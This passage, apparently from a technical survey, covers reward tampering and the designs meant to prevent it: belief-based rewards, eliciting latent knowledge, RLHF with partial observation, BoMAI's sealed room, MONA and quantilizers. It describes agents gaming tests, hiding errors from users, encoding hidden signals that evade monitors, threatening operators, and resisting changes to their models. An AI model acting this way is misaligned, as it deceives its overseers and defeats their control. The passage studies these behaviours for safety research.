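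A second complication is that some of the programs AIXI considers as models of the world stop making predictions after a while. The agent can treat this as the end of its existence, or as complete ignorance about what follows. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 earns 1 point, while action 2 earns 2 points but has a 50% chance of ending the predictions. The points at step $t$ count for $2^{-t}$. An agent that treats the gap as ignorance plans for the worst continuation, which here means 1 point per step. The two readings lead to opposite choices:

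| Policy | Value if the gap means the end | Value if the gap means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that such gaps correspond to a real chance of death. The pessimistic reading also has a computational advantage, because for suitable utility functions a program can approximate a policy's value ever more closely from below.

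None of this rules out tampering, because the usual discounted sum of rewards is itself a continuous utility function over histories. The theorem therefore also applies to agents that would cover their own cameras. It gives designers a much wider choice of goals, but they still have to find a utility function that does not reward the agent for falsifying its observations.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

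In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model.

He arrived at this by considering his own motives. He cares whether his dogs are happy, and when they are out of sight he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He bases that belief on past observations, but he wants the dogs themselves to be well, and a pleasant film about dogs would not satisfy that desire. He would avoid anything that gave him a false idea of how they were.

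For a learned model $q$, the utility of a history $h$ is

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ ranges over the possible histories of the model's internal states. The agent averages over what might be going on in the world, weighted by how likely each possibility is given everything it has seen and done. Its actions have to count as evidence here. An agent that knows it has just covered its camera will not take the new picture as news about the room.

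*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the agent learns its model from the entire history, so this kind of utility is still a function of the history. The difference is that the designers describe what they want in the world, and the agent works out what its observations imply.

Hibbard tests the idea in a small world with three hidden on/off variables. They follow a repeating seven-step pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them comes out wrong. The agent can see two of them and earns a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a simple delusion box that lets it set its own observations.

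While the agent watches, it can always guess correctly, because the hidden variable takes the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier. If it uses the box, it has to extrapolate the pattern, and the errors accumulate. The rules of the world imply the following accuracy:

| Steps without real observations | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 7 | 96% |
| 70 | 72% |
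| 700 | 50% |

The agent therefore leaves the box alone. Hibbard's proof covers this example, and he does not claim one for a broad class of agents. The proof also depends on the randomness in the example. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would neither lose nor gain anything by deluding itself.

The harder part is writing down a goal in terms of a model that does not exist yet. In Hibbard's method, the designers supply a description, and the agent matches it to something in its model after a period of learning. In the small world, the description is "the variable that is not observed". For a more realistic agent, it might be "John Smith is healthy", along with photographs and an address. The description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work in a completely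 unknown environment, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions.

### When the model itself changes

Everitt and colleagues adapt the proposal to current systems. An agent that plans with a predictive model usually summarizes its history in a belief state $B_t$, which contains what it needs to predict future observations. The belief state might be a list of probabilities or the internal values of a neural network. A belief-based rule computes reward from this state, as $R(B_t; \Theta)$, so observations matter only because they inform the agent's beliefs about the world.

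Besides being shorter than the full history, the belief state has the advantage of containing all the information the agent plans with. If the rule reads the belief state correctly, the agent cannot use a fact while hiding it from the rule.

Changing the predictive model can also reverse what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward is the first number. If a retrained model lists the same two probabilities in the opposite order, the same belief earns 0.1, and the agent now gets more reward for keeping the diamond out of the goal area.

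The agent can deal with this inconsistency in the same two ways as with a changing reward rule:

- A TI-considering agent foresees that a different model would lead its later self to act differently. It may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model, or to make sure that any new model comes with a matching change to the reward rule.
- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will always use its present model. It has no instrumental goal to influence later models, provided that the reward rule is fixed, the model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent does not plan to treat later models as evidence about the world.

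The first result is a drawback because the agent may resist training that would improve its forecasts. A TI-ignoring agent allows this training, but it does not guard the model against accidents, just as it does not guard its reward rule against them.

### The fake diamonds again

The gridworld shows how the different rules treat the two-move solution and the trick with four fake diamonds. If the goal area fills the view, the rewards per step are:

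| What the agent has done | Rule based on the view | Rule that checks for the two moves | Rule based on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed in the real diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Covered the view with four fakes | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The belief-based agent gets no reward from the fakes because it knows where they came from. It saw the real diamond before it covered its view and has not pushed the diamond since, so it still believes that the diamond is outside the goal area.

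This assumes that the belief state tracks the real diamond. A model trained to forecast observations represents only what helps it forecast them. In this world, the fakes come off when the agent tries to add a fifth fake, and what the agent observes next depends on where the real diamond is, so tracking the diamond improves the model's forecasts. If a fake could never come off, the diamond behind it would not affect any future observation, and training would not push the model to represent it.

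Designers can partly make up for this by giving reward only when the agent is nearly certain that the task is done. An agent that is 80% sure the diamond is in place then has a reason to clear its view and check. But if no possible observation would reveal whether the agent has done the task, a belief-based rule cannot reward it for doing the task.

The rule must still interpret the agent's belief state correctly. If it wrongly counts some belief states as success, the agent can game the rule and earn reward by entering those states. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent's beliefs keep a stable relation to the world if it doesn't alter its predictive model, so the beliefs can in principle be interpreted. In a large neural network, interpreting them means finding which of its many numbers represent "the diamond is in the goal area."

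### Asking the agent

Designers who cannot read an agent's beliefs might train it to report them. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to find a method for training a capable agent that accurately reports its beliefs, including those about latent things, which the people asking cannot observe directly and have to infer.

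Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem with causal influence diagrams. They use one model for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent believes it to be, which lets them separate two properties:

- An answer is truthful if it is true.
- An answer is honest if it is the agent's own best guess, the value that the agent considers most probable given what it has observed.

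A football referee who relies on linesmen may wrongly call a player offside because the linesmen made a mistake. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their accurate report and disallows a good goal. Both calls are honest but not truthful, the first because the referee lacked information and the second because the referee had a poor model of the situation.

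For an agent with neither problem, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations can settle a question, then above some level of capability its best guess is always right, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers who could always recognize a true answer could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. Even a less capable agent would maximize this reward by giving its best guess.

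In practice the reward comes from an evaluator, who may be wrong. An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct rather than the one it believes. It may know the truth but use that knowledge only when the evaluator would agree.

### An engineer who misses subtle bugs

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem by describing an agent that judges whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches the label.

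Suppose first that the engineer makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict. For example, the engineer might approve nine out of ten programs with a certain kind of timing bug. An agent that recognizes the bug earns 0.1 on average if it says the code is incorrect and 0.9 if it says the code is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes of this kind, every agent that is optimal under the training reward is an evaluation simulator.

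Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer mislabelled 10% of programs at random, the agent would earn 0.9 by giving its best guess and 0.1 by giving the opposite answer, so it would still have a reason to be honest.

Now suppose that the developers remove every program that the engineer might misjudge, so all the training labels are correct. The agent later meets code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find:

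| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: works | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Training: obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| After training: subtle bug | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The honest agent and the evaluation simulator both perform optimally in training, and more examples of the same kind would not tell them apart. This is the core of the impossibility theorem. If an evaluator never errs on the training distributions but errs on at least one other, a training strategy that treats all agents with optimal training performance the same may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

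The proof compares two goals, one that rewards the true answer and one that rewards the answer the evaluator would give. The same policies are optimal for both goals throughout training, but different policies are optimal elsewhere. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore also optimal in training, and an indifferent strategy does not exclude it.

Together, the two theorems imply that developers may get an evaluation simulator if they leave hard cases, such as subtle bugs, out of the training data. If they include these cases and the engineer's errors follow a pattern, a fully capable agent will certainly be an evaluation simulator.

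The same choice applies to the gridworld. Suppose the designers ask the agent whether the diamond is in the goal area and use its answer as its reward. They trained it to answer by checking its replies against a clear camera picture. An honest agent still gains nothing by covering the camera's view with fake diamonds. An evaluation simulator answers as a person looking at the picture would, so the fakes earn it reward, and input tampering returns through the evaluator.

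### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that an indifferent strategy "may" produce a simulator, without giving a probability. Friedl and colleagues also define indifference by what the developers know, so the theorem would still apply to a training method that produced honest agents every time if the developers had no way to rule out the alternative.

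An indifferent method could return any agent with a perfect training record, including a simulator. Avoiding this depends on whether developers can find a method that is not indifferent. They could use an agent's internals, for example by giving feedback based on tools that detect what a network represents. They could also favour some capable agents over others, perhaps those that answer with less computation. Reporting a belief might take less computation than also working out what an engineer would think of it. But a preference for less computation could favour a simulator if the engineer's judgement is simpler than the truth.

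Developers could also avoid the theorem by using an evaluator who is right in every situation the agent might meet. This is realistic only for questions that people can check.

Friedl and colleagues assume, in the developers' favour, that the agent and the developers use the same set of variables, that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. A real agent might represent code in terms that engineers have no words for, and it is unclear what an honest answer would be if a question referred to nothing in the agent's model. The theorem therefore describes a difficulty that would remain even if someone solved this translation problem.

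The result about learnable mistakes also applies only to environments with a single decision in which the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. It covers almost all of these, but it does not cover an agent whose reports change what people do next. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, including predictors designed to be honest, which a later section covers.

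### Evaluators who see only part of the world

An evaluator who reasons correctly can also be misled if they cannot see some of what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of episodes and training uses their choices to estimate how much each episode is worth. The usual theory assumes that people see everything that happens, in which case enough comparisons reveal the intended return of every episode, up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best.

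Lang and colleagues model a person who sees only observations, forms a belief about what happened, and judges each episode by its expected return given that belief. This apparent return is $G_{\text{obs}}$, and the intended return is $G$. They prove that if the state fully determines the observations, standard training will favour the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$.

Their example is an assistant that installs software while a user reads the log. The assistant can skip a difficult installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. Suppose that an attempt succeeds half of the time, and that success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 and skipping 0. These values are invented for illustration. A user who sees an empty log thinks that the assistant either hid a failure or skipped the installation, and the apparent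 return depends on how suspicious the user is:

| What the assistant does | Intended return | Apparent return, 10% suspicion of a hidden failure | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 | −3.6 |
| Installs with errors shown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

With these values, training favours hiding errors whenever the user's suspicion is below 50%. Lang and colleagues calculated the corresponding threshold for their own version of the example, and trained agents switched behaviour exactly at the predicted threshold.

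Too much suspicion leads the assistant to provide evidence that the user would rather not read. In a second example, a successful installation leaves the log empty unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which the user dislikes reading. If the user takes an empty log to mean that the assistant probably did nothing, training favours turning on detailed logging. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, instead of spending 15 minutes on it and using the rest to plan the next steps.

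They name the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the person overestimates a policy's return, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Compared with a reference policy,

- deceptive inflation means a higher $E^+$ and a higher apparent return
- overjustification means a lower $E^-$ and a lower intended return

If training settles on a policy that looks best but is not, that policy shows at least one of these failures relative to any truly best policy that looks worse. This is because average apparent return minus average intended return equals $E^+ - E^-$. The chosen policy has a higher apparent return and a lower intended return than the truly best one, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger, which requires a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both.

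### Allowing for what people cannot see

Training could account for the person's limited view. If the designers knew exactly what the person would believe after each set of observations, they could look for a return function that explains the person's choices given those beliefs.

This is sometimes enough, as in the example with detailed logging, where the user's choices determine the intended return up to a constant. In the example with hidden errors they do not, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose that a user who sees a success message considers both cases equally likely. The user's choices then determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, so they fit values of 0 for an open success and 12 for a hidden one as well as they fit the intended value of 6 for each. An assistant that learned the values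 0 and 12 would expect 4 points from hiding errors and −1 from showing them, so it would hide errors even though the designers had modelled the user's beliefs correctly.

Lang and colleagues tested this approach with a simulated person in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary training led to the wrong action in all four. Training that accounted for the person's beliefs led to the right action in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback did not determine the right action.

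They also prove that when the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. The guarantee weakens as the feedback gets closer to being ambiguous. It also requires the designers to describe a person's beliefs about complete sequences of events, but people do not form such detailed beliefs about a complicated environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about.

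Another suggestion is to combine many quick evaluations with a few laborious ones in which the evaluator sees everything. Evaluators could also question the agent about what the log leaves out, which would reduce the need to guess what the evaluators believe. But the agent would have to answer honestly, and if the same evaluators have to train it on the cases they can check, Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies to its answers.

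## Short planning horizons: sealed episodes and approval of single steps

The designs so far change what an agent is rewarded for, but designers can also limit how far ahead it looks for reward. An agent that tampers usually loses reward at first, because it has to leave its task to reach the camera or persuade the rater, and gains reward only later. Under myopic optimization, the agent chooses its actions in each step or episode only for the reward in that step or episode, so it has no reason to accept the early loss for a gain that comes afterward.

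Suppose a robot has two steps, and its reward at each step is the number of new diamonds that its camera detects. It spends the first step in one of three ways:

| First step | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Observed total | Intended total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in the nearest diamond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear the way to a pile of diamonds | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tape a picture of ten diamonds to the camera | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

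Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first action with both rewards, so the robot learns to tape up the picture. A myopic learner compares only the rewards at step 1, so it brings in the nearest diamond. By the path test, the myopic robot cannot have an instrumental goal to influence the second reward, because the objective of its first decision no longer includes that reward.

The example also shows the main drawback of myopia, since the myopic robot never clears the way to the pile, although this would double its intended total. Myopia also does not help if tampering increases reward immediately, as it did for the language models that set their own reward by grading their answers.

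### An agent in a sealed room

One way to keep some planning is to let the agent plan through a whole episode, but make sure that nothing outside the room can affect its reward until the episode is over. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe such an agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). An episode works as follows:

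1. A human operator enters a room that contains the agent's screen, and the door locks.
2. At each step, the agent prints some text, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. To leave, the operator presses a button. The computer immediately fills in a reward of 0 for all remaining steps, which ends the episode.
4. Only then does the door open.

The agent chooses actions to maximize its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode's last reward is fixed. Any power the agent gained outside would therefore come too late to increase that reward.

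The room has to block every signal as well as contain the operator. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete layers. A Faraday cage on the outside blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the computer erases its memory and explosives destroy the installation. Cohen and colleagues think the operator would face much less risk than a coal miner, and that a large company could afford the room.

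### What the agent learns

BoMAI is based on AIXI, the idealized learner behind the delusion-box argument. BoMAI considers a very large set of world models, programs that predict observations and rewards from actions. At the start of each episode, it picks the model that is most probable given its experience and follows the best plan according to that model.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and the agent learns from the results. The probability $p_i$ that this happens in episode $i$ is proportional to the information that the agent expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that

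$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big] < \infty.$$

If $\eta$ is the constant of proportionality, the agent expects an information gain of at least $p_i/\eta$ from an episode with the mentor. The mentor acts in episode $i$ with probability $p_i$, so the expected gain from that episode is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so the sum of these gains must be finite too. The mentor therefore takes control less and less often. If $p_i$ were $1/i$, for example, the mentor would handle about 14 of the first million episodes on average.

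A further theorem concerns performance. Let $V_i$ be the expected reward in episode $i$. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\big[V_i(\text{BoMAI}) - V_i(\text{mentor})\big] \geq 0,$$

which means that in the long run the agent earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, because it would draw every conclusion that its observations support. An operator who supplied enough data about cancer, for instance, might get proposals for groundbreaking research. But this is speculation, and the theorem guarantees only the mentor's level.

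Both results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses the agent considers. To guarantee this, the agent might have to consider every computable world, as AIXI does, and would then be impossible to run, like AIXI.

### The penalty on memory

The room prevents outside events from affecting the reward, but the agent acts on its own model of the world, which may be wrong about this. For example, the agent might consider whether its reward is the number the operator enters or the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. Both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. If the agent believed the second, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that ended with someone rewriting the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties does not guarantee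 good behaviour, since the agent's model must also have those properties.

To favour the first hypothesis, the design limits the memory that a world model can use while it predicts the rewards of an episode. Between episodes, a model can use unlimited memory to update its picture of the outside world. During an episode, it has only $\ell$ memory cells, and its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$ for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is ½, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

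A model in which the reward is whatever the operator enters only has to simulate the room. A model in which the reward depends on what the operator does after leaving also has to simulate those later events to predict the reward, so it should need more memory.

A model is benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode bring about. An agent that plans with a benign model sees nothing to gain outside the room. The safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. It then follows that

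$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P(\text{from some episode on, the agent's model is always benign}) = 1.$$

The proof relies on the agent's model eventually predicting as accurately as required. If the penalty is severe enough, the model very probably also ends up needing no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. By assumption, a model that is not benign cannot do both.

### How good the assumption is

The evidence for the memory assumption is slight. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten successful neural-network agents from a public leaderboard of simulated control tasks. They measured memory roughly, by the width of each network's widest hidden layer, and task size by the number of variables in the task's state. Networks for tasks with two to four variables had widths of 8 to 24, while two networks for tasks with 24 variables had widths of 400 and 1,600.

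The last two are versions of the same walking task and have the same number of variables, so something other than size explains the fourfold difference. Programmers also don't necessarily choose the smallest network that would work. The paper presents the comparison only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. A better test would check whether modelling an environment takes less memory than modelling a larger one that contains it.

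The assumption has to hold for every sufficiently accurate model, not just typical ones. A model might describe the room slightly less accurately and use the memory it saves to represent the outside world. A stricter accuracy requirement would exclude some of these models, but the proof does not establish how strict it would need to be.

The theorem also doesn't give the episode after which the agent is safe. A more severe penalty raises the probability of eventual safety, but it probably delays learning, because an accurate model also needs memory. Suppose the accurate model needs 1,000 more cells than a cruder one, and the two are otherwise equally likely. The evidence then has to favour the accurate model by a factor of $2^{1000}$ if $\beta$ is ½, and by $100^{1000}$ if $\beta$ is 0.01.

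Cohen and colleagues argue only informally about what happens in the meantime. The mentor can show the agent early on that opening the door ends its reward, and the agent should learn this simple fact long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This argument is plausible for an agent that sees little of the world, but less so for one whose operator has given it a lot of data about the world, as in the cancer example.

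### What can still go wrong in the room

The operator is part of the measurement channel, so the agent can still get more reward by influencing the operator's judgement. It therefore has a reason to give answers that are convincing, but correct only where the operator could spot an error. Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with this by trial and error. If an answer turned out to be faulty, a team of operators could use a later episode to ask the agent for the best arguments against its next proposal.

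They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator entered a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This answers threats that the operator recognizes, but it doesn't help with advice that seems good and turns out to be harmful. The agent has no particular reason to give such advice, but it also has no reason to avoid it.

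### MONA: approval instead of later rewards

A sealed room may suit an agent that answers questions, but it rules out most work that involves acting in the world. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) uses no sealed room and shortens the agent's planning horizon to a single step. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it in January 2025 and published it later that year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

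In MONA, an overseer supplies the foresight. The agent in state $s$ chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. In the example with the robot, an overseer might expect 1 later diamond from the first option, 4 from the second and none from the third. The totals are then 2, 4 and 0, so the robot clears the way to the pile. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the picture as an attempt to tamper, only to see no use in it.

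Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. Path-specific objectives, by comparison, remove only the paths through a chosen variable. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making that action look more useful than it is. The overseer scores the action the agent takes, unlike in decoupled approval.

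The method therefore targets multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps to produce the undesired reward. It removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a language model that acquired a goal of its own in earlier training might still carry out such a hack.

### Programming tests and loan applications

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both learners got the same rewards at the same steps and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

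In the first setting, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program earned reward for the share of these tests it passed, and this reward counted ten times as much as the score for the tests' correctness.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner had found the hack. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs of each method, the ordinary learner earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on a separate set of good tests.

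It isn't obvious why the MONA agent wrote better tests, since a grader that judged only correctness would give full marks to a trivial but correct test. The podcast host Filan (2025) raised this with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers. Lindner replied that with such a grader, training would favour neither kind of test, and the agent would probably keep writing the tests it was already inclined to write. He thought the actual grader also slightly preferred more comprehensive tests, as a human would. The experiment thus suggests that an overseer need not detect a hack, but probably does need to rate the hack's first step slightly below honest work.

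The second setting is the loan task described earlier, in which the model should ignore the applicant's nationality. By design, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer in 70% of cases, and nationality predicted it in all of them. Each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points per answer.

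Ordinary learning exceeded this limit, while MONA roughly reached it. A monitor penalized references to nationality, but gave both agents penalties of less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary agent conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned \$61,468 and spent \$61,113. When she was Welsh, so the right answer was to accept, the summary described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinary agent's reward and left the MONA agent's almost unchanged.

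Farquhar, in *Optimization around Control*, uses these results to argue that AI systems can learn to hide their reasoning if they have incentives both to do a task well and to avoid a certain behaviour. But the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The result is therefore better evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps than that the monitor caused them.

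### Blocking the camera

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld of 16 squares in which the agent should push one box into a hole. Each box that goes in earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent can hack this by blocking the camera with one box and then scoring with both. For example, an intended solution of 5 steps would earn 0.95 points, while a hack of 15 steps would earn 1.85.

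The agent pushed in a single box when it had a horizon of one step and accurate approval, but blocked the camera when it had a long horizon. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with a neural network that always used the hack, and the network unlearned it. This shows that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

Follow-up work by others is still limited. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reran the version of this experiment that does not use a neural network. For the neural-network version, it took the original results from the released data and compared them with new agents whose approval came from a trained classifier:

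| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The low success rate in the last row makes the absence of hacking hard to interpret. An agent that usually fails to push in even one box is unlikely to learn a longer sequence that pushes in two. Most of the new results also come from a single training run. With more training, the agents might learn the task or the hack, so it is still unclear whether MONA works with an imperfect learned overseer.

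### Hacks that need only one step

MONA does not address single actions that earn too much approval, such as a chatbot flattering its user. In the programming experiment, the agent wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that the researchers limited such programs by penalizing length.

The argument for MONA is that people can detect and fix hacks within a single step more easily than hacks spread over many steps. A longer sequence gives an agent more ways to mislead its overseer and may take it into situations that the overseer does not understand, so each step has to be short enough for a person to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps safely shorter than any that would let the agent do unacceptable harm. They acknowledge that for a system far more capable than people, this may be a severe restriction, and that nobody knows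 how short the steps would have to be.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer can forecast the value of an action in many ways, and the safety of MONA depends on which one they use. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predicts how much it would help if the overseer finished the task | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could complete |
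| Predicts how much it would help if the agent carried on | The agent can learn any plan that the overseer sees the point of |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Forecasters may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and counts the reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
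| Has the agent finish the task in reality | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second method. The frozen model that followed hints about nationality, described earlier, illustrates the failure in the fourth row.

Reward hacks can return when an overseer judges a step by forecasting its results, even if nobody observes an outcome. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this objection to myopic training in 2020, and Filan gives a version of his example. An AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves it because they imagine the finished book selling well. They don't realize that the book will sell because it is effective propaganda for AI.

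Lindner accepted that this could happen. Filan pointed out that MONA fails only if the overseer foresees the high reward but not the bad way the agent will get it. Lindner thought this was unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, though more likely for a prediction market. Filan suggested a harder case, in which the agent hands the work to a company or another program. The overseer may correctly expect the delegate to meet its target but have no idea how. Lindner had no general solution.

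### Plans that the overseer cannot foresee

MONA can produce an agent that is better than its overseer. Suppose $r^A$ is the reward that an expert with policy $\pi$ could expect to collect after the agent's action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking $a$ and then following $\pi$. By a standard theorem, an agent that does this at every step earns at least as much as the expert.

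Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the forecast comes from the best possible policy. But "best" is measured by the reward in the environment. Under a perfect forecast of observed reward, taping up the picture of diamonds would score 10 points, so the robot would do it. A more accurate forecast helps only if the overseer forecasts the intended reward.

MONA gives up any plan whose value the overseer cannot see. The standard example is move 37 in the second game that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

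Filan doubts that this example is so bad for MONA. Lee and the commentators would not have played the move, but they took it seriously once they saw it. Some opening moves that Go programs have discovered are harder for people to appreciate, though looking about ten moves ahead is often enough. He suggests training a Go program with approval from a model that plays like a strong amateur, to measure how far the program could surpass its overseer. Lindner expects a useful margin because it is easier to judge a good idea than to have one. He often recognizes a promising research proposal that he would not have thought of. He claims only that MONA might produce systems good enough for valuable work such as alignment research, not that it could match the best results of ordinary training.

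### The pull towards longer horizons

Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task, letting the agent plan for $M$ steps and relying on approval beyond that. In Camera Dropbox, a somewhat longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval, but with too long a horizon the agent hacked again. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. In a real task, designers would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

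A short horizon does not guarantee safety. An agent may take the first step of a long hack by accident, because that step scores well for another reason, and then be close enough to the reward to pursue it. Planning further ahead also does not always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct an example in which an agent that plans one step ahead earns 91 points and one that plans two steps ahead loses 91. However, they generally expect longer horizons to make a system more powerful and give it more opportunity for hacks.

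Competition is likely to favour that power. In both language-model experiments, ordinary learning scored higher on the reward that developers would see. Without the separate tests or the swapped nationalities, a developer would have had no obvious reason to prefer MONA, and a company that used it might have appeared to fall behind. This is an inference, since the experiments did not study how developers choose.

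In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still notice and fix most hacks before the hacks did serious harm, and advised improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, because training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. If developers put off shortening the horizon until monitoring fails, they may by then have products that depend on long-horizon planning, which would make the change more expensive.

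## Staying close to a trusted policy and planning for bad cases

The designs described so far change what an agent aims for, what it learns from, or how far ahead it plans. Designers can also keep a flawed objective and limit how hard the agent pursues it. Such an agent may still benefit from tampering with its reward channel, so the path test offers no assurance. Designers rely instead on keeping the agent close to a trusted policy, such as the working habits of a careful person, which rarely or never includes tampering.

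### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by expected reward and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of them. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

If the trusted policy takes action $a$ with probability $\tau(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability

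$$\pi_q(a) = \frac{\tau(a)}{q}$$

if $a$ is in the best fraction $q$, and never otherwise. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.) With $q = 1$, the agent simply imitates the trusted policy. As $q$ approaches 0, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action that the trusted policy could ever take.

Now let $c(a) \geq 0$ be the harm that an action does and that the observed reward leaves out. No action is more than $1/q$ times as likely under the quantilizer as under the trusted policy, so

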